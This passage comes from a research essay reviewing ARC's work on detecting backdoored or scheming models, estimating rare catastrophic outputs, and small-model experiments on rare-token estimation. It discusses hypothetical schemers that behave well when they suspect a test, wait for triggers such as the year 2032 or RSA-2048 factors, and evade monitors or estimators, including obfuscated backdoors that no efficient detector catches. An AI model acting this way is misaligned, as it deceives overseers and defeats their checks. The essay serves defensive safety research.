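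If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in general, because the attacker could find two functions that disagree on one input and the defender couldn't tell which was the honest one. The trigger also has to stay secret until the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has an odd exception at the trigger x* and create f* by moving the exception to another input. The honest function would then look as suspicious as the backdoored one.

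### Learning a clean copy

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues show that the best chance is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or one half if that is larger. They prove that it lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹), the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

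The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on the given function's outputs for random inputs, then check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare enough, the training data will probably contain no example of it, and the new function will give the output that the given function would have given without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with many new functions and takes a majority vote.

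In the example above, each copy would learn from about 200 million answers, so with 1,000 copies the defender would need 200 billion forward passes to collect the answers for one check. The learning method in the proof then takes exponential time. The theorem shows that the information needed for detection exists, but its method is too slow for any deployed detector.

The same strategy is faster for classes with an efficient learning algorithm. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can use random examples to produce a function that is almost always right, and can do so in time polynomial in the input length and the accuracy required. For such a class, the defender's strategy takes time polynomial in the input length, n, and in 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. The backdoor must again be rare, with ε below one over some polynomial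 in n and 1/δ.

A polynomial-time detector can still take much longer to run than U. If U takes n steps on an n-bit input and the detector takes n³, then the detector takes a million times as long as U on a 1,000-bit input.

The theorem includes the learning in every check, but the copies don't depend on the suspicious input, so a developer could train them once, as part of the one-off compute A, and then run each copy on every new input. The proof uses just over 200 × ln(1/δ) copies. For a 1% chance of error (δ = 0.01) that is 922, so c would be about 922 passes if each copy were as large as U. Fewer copies would be enough for a backdoor so rare that hardly any copy encounters it, but even a vote among three copies would quadruple the compute needed to run the model. At the same δ, the proof also allows an average of up to 3.3 million false alarms per billion ordinary inputs.

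A variant of this strategy needs only one copy. The defender draws a random function close to the given one, instead of training one from scratch, and compares the two functions' answers. With unlimited computation, this gives nearly the same guarantee. Christiano and colleagues hope that a developer could approximate the draw by adding random noise to a network's parameters, which would bring c down to about one pass, but they don't have a theorem for this approximation.

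### Counting the steps in a decision tree

A defender doesn't always need to learn anything. In one rather contrived class, each function is a random-looking rule plus one openly listed exception. Nobody could learn the rule from examples, but the defender can easily check whether the suspicious input is the exception. Decision trees are a more natural example.

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. The defender runs the tree on the suspicious input, counts how many different bits the tree reads, and flags the input if there are too many. This method needs no other examples and takes the same time as evaluating the tree once, up to a constant factor. If the detector can watch the tree's original run, it only has to keep a count.

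Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the acceptable error is 1%. A random input reaches a leaf that depends on k bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender flags any leaf with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less, which is any leaf that depends on at least 17 bits. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on at most 1% of random inputs.

The defender catches the trigger because the trigger usually follows a long path through the backdoored tree. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 10 billion, the two paths together must examine at least 34 bits. Because the trigger is random, there is at least a 99% chance that its path in the honest tree examines 16 bits or fewer. If so, its path in the backdoored tree must examine at least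 18, and the defender flags it.

Of the defences with a proof, only this one runs as fast as the model it watches. A 1% false-alarm rate can still produce 10 million false alarms over a billion inputs. Reducing that rate to one in a million would require the backdoor to affect fewer than one input in 10¹⁸.

Christiano and colleagues call the tree defence "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function reached its answer. MAD is based on the same idea, and they hope that similar defences exist for other classes. But Thomas Read found that a simple version can fail on a Boolean formula made of AND and OR gates, with a backdoor triggered by a single input. If inputs are 50 bits long, a random input has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being the trigger. Yet at every gate, each possible combination of incoming values occurs for at least an eighth of random inputs, so a detector that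 looked for rare combinations at individual gates would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

Read's formula has an equivalent form in which the backdoor is obvious, because one component switches on for only about one in 560 trillion random inputs. A developer could rewrite the formula once and then monitor that component with almost no extra computation. But the developer would first need a way to find that form, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient defence for formulas in general.

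### When no efficient detector exists

Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient detector can work for circuits in general, which ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that circuits can be scrambled (obfuscated), as described earlier, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour produced a scrambled version.

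The attacker begins with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random. The honest function f is a scrambled version of that function. To create f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger. The punctured key still gives the correct bit for every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the bit for the trigger. The attacker writes the wrong bit for the trigger directly into the circuit, then scrambles the circuit.

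The defender can't detect this. A circuit with the punctured key and the correct bit written in behaves exactly like f, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. That circuit differs from f* only in the value of the written bit. Without the original key, the correct bit looks random, so the defender can't tell whether the written bit is right or wrong.

The result applies to defenders with any polynomial running time, whose advantage over guessing shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as inputs get longer. Giving the detector a thousand passes per input instead of one would make no real difference, and neither would a long one-off analysis of the finished circuit, if it also ran in polynomial time. The obstacle is purely computational, since f and f* disagree on only one input in 2ⁿ and a defender with unlimited computation would almost always win.

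| Class of functions | Defender's method | Running time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Any class, if ε is small compared with 1/d | Train many copies and vote | Exponential |
| Efficiently learnable classes | Train many copies and vote | Polynomial in n and 1/δ |
| Polynomial-size decision trees with uniform inputs | Count the bits examined | A constant multiple of one evaluation |
| All polynomial-size circuits | None that is efficient | No polynomial is enough |

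In safe distillation, the developer also has T, but querying it before deployment wouldn't help against this attack. Suppose T behaves like f and U behaves like f*. They give the same answer on every input except the trigger, so the developer could tell them apart only by running T on the trigger, and the purpose of safe distillation is to avoid running T on deployment inputs.

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* describes a method that partly gets around the impossibility result. Before deployment, the developer collects trusted answers to random inputs. Many circuits of limited size fit all these answers. For each new input, a second AI, which is untrusted but has unlimited computing power, must prove that enough of those circuits agree with U's answer. If it can't, the developer flags the input. Checking the proof takes polynomial time, and the method works for all polynomial-size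 circuits when the trigger is uniformly random.

The second AI still has to do the exponential work for every input. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify each circuit, there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits to count. The post's list of improvements needed for practical use includes removing both these extremely hard computations and the need to consult the second AI during deployment.

### Trained networks and the record of their training

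The random trigger is probably the least realistic part of the game. A schemer would choose when to act by reasoning about whether it was in deployment, and a copy trained on its answers might learn to reason the same way, since ordinary training produced the schemer. The copies would then match U's output on the trigger, and the vote would approve it. ARC expects the same problem with other methods of finding a more "normal" version of the model, because scheming may be the sort of general strategy that these methods select.

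The trigger in the game also comes from the same distribution as the defender's examples, but a real trigger might never appear in the training data, like evidence that the year is 2032. The decision-tree defence makes the stronger assumption that every bit of the input is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is not true of the text in a chatbot request.

The assumption that the backdoor is rare is more plausible. If the honest and scheming versions of a model often disagreed on the training data, training would correct the bad behaviour. ARC argues that when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, any bad behaviour that survives probably occurs at a rate much lower than 1/d, as the theorem for unlimited computation requires.

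The impossibility result depends on a very skilled attacker. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a punctured, obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC finds it much more plausible that a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, given how little researchers understand about how most networks work internally. So fast detection may be possible for trained networks, but a method with a guarantee has to rely on a property that not all circuits have.

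A detector might run as fast as the model if it can use information the developer gets from watching the network being trained. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the original key could compute the correct bit for any input and compare it with the circuit's answer. This takes one evaluation of the pseudorandom function, which is no slower than running the circuit, whereas no polynomial-time detector could solve the problem without the key.

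The training record that ARC wants to keep might serve the same purpose for a neural network. Whenever the model learned a new fact, the developer would add it to the explanation. If the model later made a plan that relied on chemistry unknown to humans, the explanation would contain that chemistry, so an estimate based on it could account for the plan's consequences. ARC thinks a developer could probably extract all such facts during training.

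It is unclear what in a training record would take the place of the key. The attacker in the game has one short secret, whereas training makes an enormous number of small changes to the weights, and nothing marks the ones that taught the model to scheme. The attacker also starts from an honest function, but training may never produce an honest version of the model, which would leave nothing in the record to compare U with. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, but for now the argument for using training records is mostly an analogy with the key.

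A complete record would also be far too large to consult on every input, since a million training steps on a network with a trillion parameters could change individual weights 10¹⁸ times. To keep up with U, the detector would need a much shorter summary, which the developer would have to produce during training, before knowing which facts a schemer would use.

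## Estimating catastrophe probability before deployment instead of filtering every output

If no detector can keep up with the model it watches, a developer could try to do the hard work before release. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC imagines an AI engineering assistant, M, that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). People want its help with all sorts of projects, but it must never suggest something that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The catastrophe detector, C, outputs 1 for such an action and 0 for any other. The developer estimates

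P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from a distribution of inputs D

and trains M to lower it. Neither C nor the estimator has to run after release.

### Why not filter every output?

ARC assumes that C is fast enough to use in training but too slow to check every action in deployment and block the bad ones. By default, it pictures C as a weaker AI that the developer trusts, with much more time to think than M has. C could examine each part of an action in detail, question M about it, run experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand. Suppose C, like the slow trusted model in the previous section, takes 10,000 forward passes per output, or 10 trillion for a billion outputs. If C were as fast as M, the developer could simply filter every output and would lose most of the reason to estimate catastrophe probability before deployment.

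ARC notes in a footnote that filtering could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback action. For example, if an AI is managing a power grid during a cascading failure, blocking its next command might black out a whole region. A filter can only reject an action, whereas training is supposed to produce a model that suggests a good one.

A slow detector can still make mistakes. ARC thinks the method could work even if C catches only a small fraction of catastrophes, because a scheming model would still trigger it more often than an honest one. For example, a vault robber who is very good at tampering might still be caught one time in a trillion, and training could lower that probability. The method would fail if M knew of catastrophic actions that C had no chance of recognising, or if honest models triggered C by accident more often than schemers did by mistake.

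ARC proposes handling cases where M can fool C by adding an anomaly detector, A, which fires when an action passes C for an unusual reason. The developer would train M to lower the chance that either C or A fires. All the computation for mechanistic anomaly detection would then happen during training. The developer would no longer get a result for each real output, but a slow A would be much more practical.

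### Finding risks that no sample shows

Developers already use adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model on them. This doesn't help with inputs too rare for the red team to find. Users may also search harder than the red team did, and a scheming model may behave well whenever it suspects a test.

ARC suggests treating the red team's procedure as the distribution D and estimating the probability that it will produce a catastrophic input, even if it never has. A schemer that is very good at recognising tests will still have some chance of mistaking a test for a real opportunity. Since catastrophic plans are too complex to produce by accident, that chance should be far higher than an honest model's chance of catastrophe. A rough estimate is therefore enough. If the true probabilities were 10⁻¹⁵ for the schemer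 and 10⁻⁴⁰ for the honest model, an estimate off by a factor of a million would still distinguish them.

In ARC's example of how structure helps, C fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply them. That takes about 3 million samples, roughly 300 billion times fewer.

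In practice it would take more than 3 million samples. A million samples per condition would have only about a 25% chance of including all three conditions, and missing any of them makes the estimate zero. A hundred million samples per condition would give each probability to within about 10%. The saving is still very large, but if the three conditions always occurred together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

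### Following a distribution through the network

To find such structure automatically, ARC's simplest methods follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of one input at a time. If C is also a neural network, M and C together form one larger network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe. The estimator starts with D, approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and so on up to the output. Its estimate is the probability it assigns to an output of 1.

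One version approximates the activations at each layer with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions that is fully described by a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. Networks often apply a ReLU after a dense layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is no longer Gaussian. The estimator calculates the new means and covariances, then uses the Gaussian with those values for the next step.

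Covariances can matter a lot for rare events. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and C fires when their sum exceeds 8. If they are independent, the sum has variance 2 and C fires about once in 130 million inputs. If their covariance is 0.9, the sum has variance 3.8 and C fires about once in 49,000. An estimator that tracked only means and variances would take about as much compute as a couple of forward passes, but it would give one in 130 million in both cases.

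Tracking the covariances takes much more compute. A layer with weights W turns the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. For a layer of width n, this takes two n × n matrix products, or about 2n³ multiplications, compared with n² for a forward pass. At n = 4,096, one estimate therefore takes about as much compute as 2n = 8,192 forward passes. Ordinary sampling with that budget would probably miss anything rarer than about 1 in 8,000, while the Gaussian method can return an estimate like 10⁻⁴⁰.

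8,192 passes is negligible compared with a deployment of a billion inputs. But the estimator also has to go through C, which we assumed takes 10,000 times as much compute as M. If C's layers are as wide as M's, one estimate through both takes about 82 million passes. The developer also needs many estimates, because M changes during training, and gradients to know how to change M. Computing gradients typically triples the compute. The table measures all compute in forward passes of M.

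| Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---:|
| One Gaussian estimate through M alone | 8,192 |
| One Gaussian estimate through M and C | 82 million |
| 10,000 estimates through M and C, with gradients | 2.5 trillion |
| Running C on a billion outputs | 10 trillion |
| Running C on a trillion outputs | 10 quadrillion |

On these assumptions, estimating in advance takes less total compute than filtering if the model handles more than about 250 million inputs. Averaged over a trillion inputs, the estimate adds about 2.5 passes per input, compared with 10,000 for the filter.

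A real language model would be harder to analyse because it has a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt, and these lists are correlated. Tracking the covariances between all positions in a 1,000-token prompt raises the ratio from about 8,000 to about 8 million. If that applied to C as well, the developer would need about 250 billion inputs to break even with the filter. Listing only the covariances that matter, as described earlier for circuits, could reduce this number.

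C might also reason for many pages, choose words at random or run other programs. When an audience member raised this sort of problem, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle all of it, including a model that calls a Python interpreter. He said this sounds "kind of scarily ambitious".

### What the Gaussian method misses

ARC considers layer-by-layer methods fundamentally flawed, mainly because they discard information about how the network computed each activation. Suppose the first layer computes h(x), a complicated function whose output looks like a coin flip, and the second layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two values agree. They always agree, but an estimator that has discarded how the first value was computed treats them as independent coin flips and gives a 50% chance of agreement. If C fired only when 30 such checks all passed, it would fire every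 time, but the estimated probability would be about one in a billion.

A better estimator could model all the layers at once, but its distribution might include combinations of activations that no input can produce. A network that checks its own consistency would then appear to fail checks that it always passes. Restricting the distribution to possible combinations avoids this, but it makes every estimate exactly right for some distribution of real inputs, so the estimator can't return a probability above zero unless a catastrophic input exists. Finding out whether one exists may be infeasible. ARC suggests tracking only summary statistics, such as means and covariances, instead of a full distribution, even if no distribution could have all of them.

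ARC also describes a method that represents each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. A developer would normally choose the features that best describe the whole distribution of activations, but those may be useless for rare events. A "lethality" feature might help a lot in estimating the chance of catastrophe but hardly at all in describing ordinary behaviour. ARC doesn't yet know how to score features so that a search would keep this one.

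Training M against the estimate makes all these errors more dangerous. Training can lower the estimate by making M safer or by changing M so that the estimator underestimates its risk. Gradient descent will use whichever is easier, and a circuit like the repeated h(x) would be enough to mislead the estimator. The former ARC researcher therefore thinks the estimates would have to be very reliable before anyone trained on them. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* adds that the search for explanations must not bias the estimate either, for example by keeping only the explanations that make M look safe.

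On small language models, these methods have so far beaten naive sampling but not the best sampling methods. The compute figures above are for a method that would have to improve substantially before its estimates were informative.

### Choosing the inputs

Even a perfect estimator only gives the probability of catastrophe on D, so D has to include the dangerous inputs M might receive in deployment. Hilton's example is again the model that waits until 2032 to attack. A red team could write fake newspaper articles from that year, but the model might detect an implausible detail, such as the name of the president. So the red team randomises the details it isn't sure about. Suppose there are five such details with 100 options each, and only one combination triggers the attack. A random article then has a 1 in 10 billion chance of triggering it, so the red team would probably never see it happen.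 But an estimator might detect that M has one neuron checking each detail and that something bad happens when they all fire together.

This makes the red team's job easier, since it only needs to put some probability on the right article. ARC also suggests adding noise to the training inputs or using other AI systems to modify them. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every catastrophic one. But most inputs drawn from it would be gibberish, and making M safe on gibberish might not make it safe in practice.

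The former ARC researcher doubts that red teams can do this well. Describing a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic is already hard. The red team also has to guess that M might misbehave somewhere in that distribution, without being able to point to an example.

A developer who wants the real failure rate, for instance to show a regulator, faces a related problem. Suppose a model M misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The real rate depends on the people who write the prompts, so no analysis of M's weights can be sure to find it. ARC accepts this and says the estimate only needs to include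 correlations that M itself has learned. That seems reasonable for catching a schemer, but it wouldn't give the developer an accurate failure rate.

ARC's 2026 account of its research suggests learning about the inputs from samples and using mechanistic methods only for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, which isn't true of ordinary inputs. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this approach.

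### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody is known to have factored it, but anyone can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. Suppose a scheming model behaves perfectly until it sees the factors in a prompt, and then attacks. Computers will probably be able to factor the number one day, so the model could eventually see the factors and attack.

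If D fills a prompt with random digits, the chance of producing one of the factors is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Suppose the estimator is exact. If C also has false alarms on one output in 10¹⁵, the estimate would be about 10⁻¹⁵, and removing the trigger would lower it by only about 10⁻³⁰⁸. That change is too small to affect training, so the trigger would remain. More compute wouldn't help, because the estimate is already correct.

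The first of ARC's two replies is to let D include inputs that nobody can write down. The red team could specify "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An estimator might then work out from M's structure that M attacks on all such prompts, and training could remove the trigger. Hilton gives a similar example with hash functions, which are hard to reverse. D could be all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. This seems like a good answer when the red team thinks of the right puzzle, but M's trigger could be a different puzzle or an event that only M can predict.

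In the second, more ambitious reply, ARC wants the estimate to use all the information about future inputs contained in M or the process that trained it. If M predicts that somebody will publish the factors one day, the estimator should use that prediction instead of the 1 in 10³⁰⁸ probability calculated for random digits.

ARC illustrates the idea with a model that attacks whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, where a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Counting the solutions exactly is probably infeasible. If the formula was picked at random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, is a sensible estimate of the probability of an attack. If training selected a formula that is unusually easy to satisfy, this estimate could be far too low. But in that case the information that made the formula unusual was available during training, so an estimator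 that followed training could use it too, with a similar amount of computation.

"A similar cost" could mean doubling the compute for training, which ARC calls a 100% alignment tax and considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. For a $100 million training run, this would add a one-off cost of $100 million, compared with $5 million under the 5% budget discussed earlier.

It is less clear what the estimator would need to detect. The former ARC researcher spent a year trying to understand what it means to know as much as the model or its training process, and says he still can't explain it. One clear interpretation is that a scheming model, when it plans its attack, assigns some probability to the signal appearing. But extracting that probability from a model that wants to hide it is much the same problem as finding out whether the model thinks the diamond is still in the vault. The information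 is present only when the model makes its plan, so he doesn't see how following a distribution through the network would help.

I think *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is right about the methods that exist now, since the Gaussian method has no step that could read M's beliefs about the future. ARC's 2026 reply is more optimistic. ARC now hopes to learn the facts about the environment needed to predict M's loss, and expects these to include everything M could have learned from training. But this isn't ARC's main work, and ARC hasn't tested it.

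In an earlier comment on the same post, Hilton listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the three objections that concerned him most. He said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three. Hilton had the more modest hope that if ARC could explain neural networks well enough, the explanations would probably be useful for something, even if the plans for using them changed.

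### Estimating the risk around each real input

A developer could instead estimate the risk for each input as it arrives, which would remove the need to guess what people will ask. If a prompt contained the factors of RSA-2048, the estimator would start from that prompt, and the estimated risk could jump from 1 in 10³⁰⁸ to nearly 1.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe is useful when something is still uncertain, such as which words M will choose, what a web search will return or how a long task will continue. For example, before an AI agent started a task with 1,000 steps, an estimate could show that some possible continuations were catastrophic, whereas a filter could detect the danger only when the agent reached the dangerous step. For a single fixed output, there is no probability to estimate because C either flags it or doesn't.

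However, this would take even more compute than the filter. One Gaussian estimate through M and C takes about 82 million passes, so estimates for a billion inputs would take 82 quadrillion. The filter, which runs C once on each output, would take 10 trillion passes and would also catch the attack triggered by the RSA factors if C could recognise it.

ARC's more general target for estimators has the same problem. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that an estimator using a model's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. ARC states the principle for a model with two inputs, a context and a random part, so the context could be a user's request. But the compute budget is measured in runs of M and C together, and even one run takes slightly more compute than the filter. Detecting a one-in-a-million risk by sampling takes about a million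 runs, or 10 billion passes for one request. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, but the principle doesn't imply that this is possible.

ARC also requires it to be accurate only on average over random contexts, because a context could contain a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover. A schemer's trigger could be one of the unusual contexts where the estimate is wrong. The 2026 reply says that a very specific question may need advice in addition to the main explanation. A run-time estimate would require finding any such advice while the user waits.

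The estimate would take too much computation unless the work before deployment made it unnecessary to go through C each time. In Hilton's example, an analysis that found the neurons behind the 2032 attack would let a developer watch those few neurons with almost no extra computation. But a developer who knew which neurons to watch would usually do better to remove the attack in training. A monitor that watched only those neurons would also miss any trigger the analysis hadn't found. And when the monitor did detect something, it would need a safe action to take instead, which in some emergencies doesn't exist.

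## The cost of estimating rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested low probability estimation on language models small enough to check the answers by brute force. As a harmless, easily defined stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token, such as "tree". Each method could run the model about 65,536 times per estimate. The most accurate methods searched for prompts that produce the token. A method based on ARC's ideas was less accurate than these but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

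### A test with known answers

The three models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. They were trained on web text and Python code. Their activations are vectors of 512 numbers, and their vocabulary has 48,262 tokens. Each model gives every token a score, called a logit, and always outputs the token with the highest score, so all the randomness comes from the prompt.

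Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions over prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces hexadecimal characters, another English words, and a third capital letters after "He screamed:". Others imitate Python code or Spanish. Apart from a few fixed tokens, every token is drawn independently of the rest, so the English prompts have the right mix of words but make no sense. Independence is a big simplification, but it makes the exact probability of any prompt easy to calculate, which the search methods need.

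To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counted the outputs, a total of about 103 billion forward passes for the 24 combinations of model and distribution. For most combinations, they picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

The budget of 65,536 passes is too small for ordinary sampling over most of this range. A token with a probability of 1 in 10 million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples, though the chance is nearly half for tokens at the top of the range. A method that could form as many useful combinations as the square of its sample size, about 4.3 billion, might still measure the rarest tokens.

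### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Importance sampling draws prompts from an altered distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when the last two tokens of the prompt are both "oak", and "oak" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each position. The true probability of "tree" is then one in a million. If the altered distribution raises the probability of "oak" to one half at both positions, about a quarter of the sampled prompts will produce "tree". Each of these prompts is 250,000 times as likely as it was under the original distribution, so it counts as 1/250,000 of an example. Multiplying a quarter by 1/250,000 gives the true probability of one in a million, and a few dozen samples are enough to get close to it.

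In symbols, if p is the original distribution and q the altered one, the estimate is the average over samples from q of

p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model outputs the token on x, otherwise 0)

The difficulty is finding a good q. If q covers only some of the prompts that produce the token, the estimate will usually be too low, and if the search finds none of them, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding q. The first, which I'll call token reweighting, treats each position in the prompt separately. (Its full name is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling.) It works as follows:

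1. Draw 256 prompts from the current distribution.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely, by an amount that depends on a setting called the temperature.
4. Repeat for 256 batches, and average the corrected estimates from all of them.

The first method can't represent a rule like "the last two tokens must match", because it chooses each token independently. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk spend more time on prompts that give the target a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get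 around a model's safety training. They ran 32 walks at once and discarded the first third of each, so the method generated 98,304 prompts to keep 65,536.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on random prompts, fits a distribution to some of the model's internal numbers, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. It doesn't need to find any prompt that produces the token.

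The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Hilton explains that the probability of a rare output depends on the tails of the distribution, which didn't look Gaussian even though the bulk roughly did.

The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), transforms the 512 activations just before the model calculates its logits so that they are uncorrelated. It then looks for the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model output the target token. QLD splits each sample into a part along the direction of that change, a, and everything else, b. Using the presumption of independence, it combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce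 the token.

For example, suppose the token appears only if a and b are both unusually high, and each is high enough once in 10,000 samples, independently. The true probability is then 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 samples, there will be about 6.6 high values of a and 6.6 of b, but almost certainly no sample with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, which matches the true probability. For each b, the values of a that produce the token form a single interval, so QLD can sort the a's and count the successes quickly instead of checking every pair.

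How much this helps depends on how evenly the cause of the rare output is split between a and b. Wu and Hilton work through a simplified case with two Gaussian variables. For a probability of one in a billion, their formulas give about 32,000 samples if both variables matter equally and 100,000 if one matters twice as much. If only one matters, QLD needs about a billion samples, the same as ordinary sampling.

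The estimate will also be biased if a and b aren't independent, and making them uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, a number chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines it. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the search methods. So its main problem was the independence assumption, which more compute wouldn't fix.

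### What one estimate cost

The budget of 65,536 model calls does not cover all of the computation. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran these methods and measured the cost per target token. The table shows their figures for the two-layer model. The last column converts their operation counts into forward passes, assuming that the count for token reweighting covers 65,536 passes.

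| Method | Seconds | Operations | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QLD, after collecting the shared samples | 1.33 | 3.3 trillion | 9,500 |
| Token reweighting, without gradients | 72 | 23 trillion | 65,536 |
| Random walk, with gradients | 132 | 69 trillion | 197,000 |

QLD needs much less compute per token because it can use the same 65,536 samples for every target. Divided among 256 tokens, that is only 256 forward passes per token. The remaining compute, equivalent to about 9,500 passes, goes to calculations specific to each token. Most of that work seems to be comparing the target's logit with those of the other 48,261 tokens, so it should be equivalent to fewer forward passes in a model with more layers.

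The search methods must be run separately for each token. At 65,536 passes per token, 256 tokens take about 17 million passes, far fewer than the 4.3 billion used to find the true probabilities by brute force. But covering all 48,262 tokens would take about 3.2 billion passes, even without gradients. A developer who needs every token could reasonably use brute force instead, since it measures them all at once.

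Before estimating, Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature separately for each search method, model and distribution, trying nine values on 100 less-rare tokens. If each trial used the full budget, tuning took about 59 million passes per combination, 3.5 times as many as the 256 estimates took.

Nobody ran these estimators on every input of a deployed model. The earlier figure of 65.5 trillion extra passes for a billion inputs assumed 65,536 passes per estimate. Using the measured compute for the random walk, the total would be about 197 trillion. QLD's shared samples wouldn't help much if each request defined a new distribution, because the developer would have to collect new samples each time. There would be no reason to repeat the estimate for an unchanged distribution, since the estimate would stay the same.

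All this computation estimates the probability of a single token, which a developer could block with a simple filter. For a realistic catastrophe, a catastrophe detector would also have to check each sample. The detector from the previous section takes 10,000 passes per output, so checking 65,536 samples would take about 655 million passes.

### How accurate the estimates were

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

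p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimating a risk more heavily. The table gives the averages over the eight distributions. The last column gives the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from a second set of scores that treat overestimates and underestimates equally.

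| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14× |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12× |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9× |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7× |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5× |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would return zero for nearly all of these tokens. Both search methods beat QLD on average. QLD beat the constant guess, but by a smaller margin on the larger models. The random walk overtook token reweighting as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which token reweighting ignores.

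Results varied widely around these averages. On the puzzle-like prompts in one distribution, the random walk scored 0.55 with the four-layer model and QLD scored 2.39. On Spanish prompts, QLD beat the random walk with all three models.

### Is this bad news for ARC's approach?

The former ARC researcher calls the experiment a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He doesn't think the result is conclusive, since these were only the first experiments, but he says it certainly shouldn't count as evidence in ARC's favour.

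Hilton agrees that black-box methods, which search for inputs, currently perform better. He still expects white-box methods, which use the model's internal structure, to outperform them eventually, because search is hopeless in some cases. For example, suppose a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Hashes are so hard to reverse that importance sampling will estimate the probability of any particular hash as zero, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

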